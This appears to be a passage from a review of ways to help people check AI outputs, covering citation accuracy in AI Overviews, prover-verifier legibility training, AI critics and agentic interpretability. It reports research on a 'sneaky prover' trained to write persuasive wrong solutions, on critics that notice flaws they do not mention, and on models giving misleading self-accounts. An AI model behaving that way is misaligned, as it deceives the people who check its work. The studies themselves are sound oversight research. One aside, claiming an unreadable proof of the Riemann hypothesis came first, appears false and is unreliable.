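In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and studied the AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported 57 per cent of the statements with citations. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages. Of the overviews for risky questions, 18 per cent had no sources, compared with 6 per cent for other questions.

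*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) mentions a 2025 study in which about 30 per cent of statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support, but it is hard to read a trend from such figures because each team used its own questions and its own way of checking. Comparing a claim with only the beginning of the cited passage, for example, inflates the unsupported share severalfold, according to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026).

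A citation doesn't necessarily show where a statement came from. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside one system and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. This doesn't matter to someone checking the statement, as long as the passage supports it.

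A cited passage helps people check an answer only if they read it. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed the browsing of 900 American adults through March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1 per cent of their visits to pages with an AI Overview, and clicked on ordinary search results about half as often as on pages without one. Many of these searches were probably too trivial to be worth checking. But when Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, told 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, the students still clicked on at most about 12 per cent of the references.

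People behave differently when the evidence is already on the screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on claims, one of which was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Each verdict had two short documents beside it, which people could open without leaving the page. Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

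Written explanations made people less thorough. Of the participants who got an explanation, 55 to 57 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 83 per cent of those who saw only the AI's verdict and its level of certainty. Even so, explanations did not make people accept more wrong verdicts. Participants used the AI's verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong. Everyone had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents contributed to that difference. Judging the AI was also the participants' only task, which isn't the case for someone looking up a symptom.

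The strongest objection to relying on citations comes from Agnoli and colleagues. They used a language model to grade the AI Overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found that an overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its sources supported it. A well-supported answer can still repeat a poor web page exactly, or omit the one warning that the patient needed. The overviews earned 54 per cent of the available points for accuracy but only 22 per cent for completeness, and checking the sentences in an overview doesn't show what is missing.

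### Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check

Citations suit facts that someone has already written down. To check a chain of reasoning, the reader has to follow its steps, and training can make them harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for right answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible.

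Their remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which was a thousandth of the prover's size in the main experiment. Before each problem, the prover receives one of two roles. The helpful prover should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and the sneaky prover should write an incorrect one that convinces it.

The researchers begin each round by training a fresh copy of the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Its training data includes examples from earlier rounds, so it learns from the tricks that the sneaky prover has already found. They then train the prover against this verifier. If the verifier scores a solution 0.8 above the average for that problem, a helpful prover gains 0.8 points if the solution is right and loses 0.8 if it is wrong. A sneaky prover loses 0.8 if the solution is right and gains 0.8 if it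 is wrong. In either role, the prover loses a full point for any solution that scores below average, so it always has an incentive to be convincing.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. It might translate "five fewer than twice as many" as 2 × (n − 5) and then do the rest correctly. The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate while its solutions stayed readable.

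The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as its training went on, even though it was trained to write for a small model and no person had taken part in the training. A pilot study, which the researchers say had design flaws, suggests that the sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot too.

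The helpful prover, trained to write readable proofs, ended up much more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than a model trained only to get right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. They suggest avoiding it by having a model first work out the answer by any method and then write a separate proof for the reader. Something similar happened with the Riemann hypothesis, where a proof that nobody could read came first and a readable edition of the code came later.

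A bigger limitation is that the game needs problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a solution deserves a reward. Known answers are easy to get for school maths but not for most questions people want an AI to help with. Training also became unstable, and the solutions hard to read, when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have fixed this. But if the method fails when the gap in ability is wide, it will be least useful for the systems furthest ahead of people.

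A legible solution is a justification, not a process explanation.

### AI critics

Another approach has an AI look for flaws in an output. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticize summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws that they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead the reader. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. But the researchers found signs that models can detect flaws that they don't mention, so a text may have flaws even when the model reports none.

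McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). People inserted bugs into programs and described them, and the researchers trained a critic on these examples. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to human ones 63 per cent of the time. The critic also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers.

However, the critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. In an invented example, 10 of 100 programs contain a serious bug, and a critic finds eight of these but also reports a bug in 18 of the 90 good programs. The reviewer gets 26 warnings, of which only eight are real. The critic is still useful, because only two of the 74 programs it passes have a bug. But a reviewer who believes every warning will try to fix 18 programs that already worked. McAleese and colleagues found that people working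 with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

The harm done by a critic's invented flaw depends on how easily someone can test it. A programmer can quickly check whether a program crashes on an empty list by running it on one, but a doctor may need a week of tests to find out that a diagnosis didn't overlook a rare blood disorder.

Tian and colleagues used a system to critique the user's reasoning. In their house-price experiment, one group chose a price and marked the facts that had led them to it. The system then looked for weak points in that reasoning. If someone had predicted a medium price from the age and size of a house, it might ask how their confidence would change if they also considered the kitchen. It showed how its own confidence changed, along with figures from past sales, only after asking the question, and it never revealed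 its own prediction.

People in this group accepted the AI's wrong answers less often than people who saw a recommendation (54 per cent against 67), but they also missed more of its right ones (28 per cent against 20). If the AI is right about 80 houses in 100, they avoid two or three more of its mistakes but miss about six more of its right answers. Consistent with this, their accuracy did not improve. They also found the task more demanding. Overreliance fell mainly among people who knew something about house prices, were very familiar with AI or had a degree, perhaps because a question about your reasoning helps only if you know enough to answer it.

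### A model that teaches people about itself

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Been Kim and colleagues (2025) propose agentic interpretability, in which a model helps its users understand how it behaves in general. The model takes the initiative in explaining itself, so users don't have to think of the questions. Over several exchanges, it infers what the user believes about it and uses this to choose what to explain next.

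Suppose the doctor thinks that her diagnostic system finds coeliac disease only in thin patients. The system could prompt her to predict its diagnosis for a heavy patient with the same blood results, show her its actual diagnosis, and then discuss the difference with her. A general description of the system might never address her mistake.

The usual alternative is to examine the model's internal workings. This doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but researchers have to know what to look for, and what they find may mean nothing to someone such as a doctor. In one study, researchers combined the two approaches to teach grandmasters chess concepts found inside AlphaZero.

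Been Kim and colleagues accept that conversing with a model gives a less complete picture of it than inspecting it, and that conversation is poorly suited to high-stakes safety work if the model may be deceptive. The experiments with planted hints suggest that a model can give a misleading account of itself even without deceptive intent. A system that has information about its user's beliefs can also more easily tell her what she wants to hear.

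The approach is hard to test because the user's replies shape the conversation, so no two users get the same lesson. One reasonable measure would be whether the doctor can predict the system's answers to new cases better than she could before the conversation. Agentic interpretability is still a proposal, as is the broader programme of Koon (2025), who argues in *A Beautiful Mind* that people and AI systems may need shared concepts and a common mental model to reason together.

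### How the forms compare

The table compares these designs with the other forms of explanation. "Helps" means a test or a real case showed people doing the activity better. "Mixed" means results conflict, the tests were small or indirect, or the benefit came with a comparable drawback. "Proposed" means people have argued for the use, or the law requires it, without evidence that it works. A dash means there is no test or developed proposal to report.

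Most of the tests concern checking, and for disputing a decision there are only proposals.

| Form | Check | Dispute | Build on | Work with the AI | Reason in a group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature importance | Mixed | Proposed | Helps | Mixed | – |
| Similar cases | Mixed | – | – | – | – |
| Counterfactual | No gain found | Proposed | – | – | – |
| Written explanation | Mixed | Proposed | Helps | Mixed | Mixed |
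| Certificate or formal proof | Helps | – | Mixed | – | Proposed |
| Questioning the system | Mixed | Proposed | Mixed | Proposed | – |
| Debate between AI systems | Mixed | – | – | – | Proposed |
| Concept transfer | – | – | Mixed | – | – |
| Model reconciliation | – | – | – | Mixed | – |
| Evaluative AI | Mixed | – | – | – | – |
| Cognitive forcing | Mixed | – | – | – | – |
| Answers with sources | Mixed | – | Mixed | – | – |
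| Training for legibility | Helps | – | – | – | – |
| AI critics | Helps | – | – | – | Mixed |
| Agentic interpretability | – | – | Proposed | Proposed | – |
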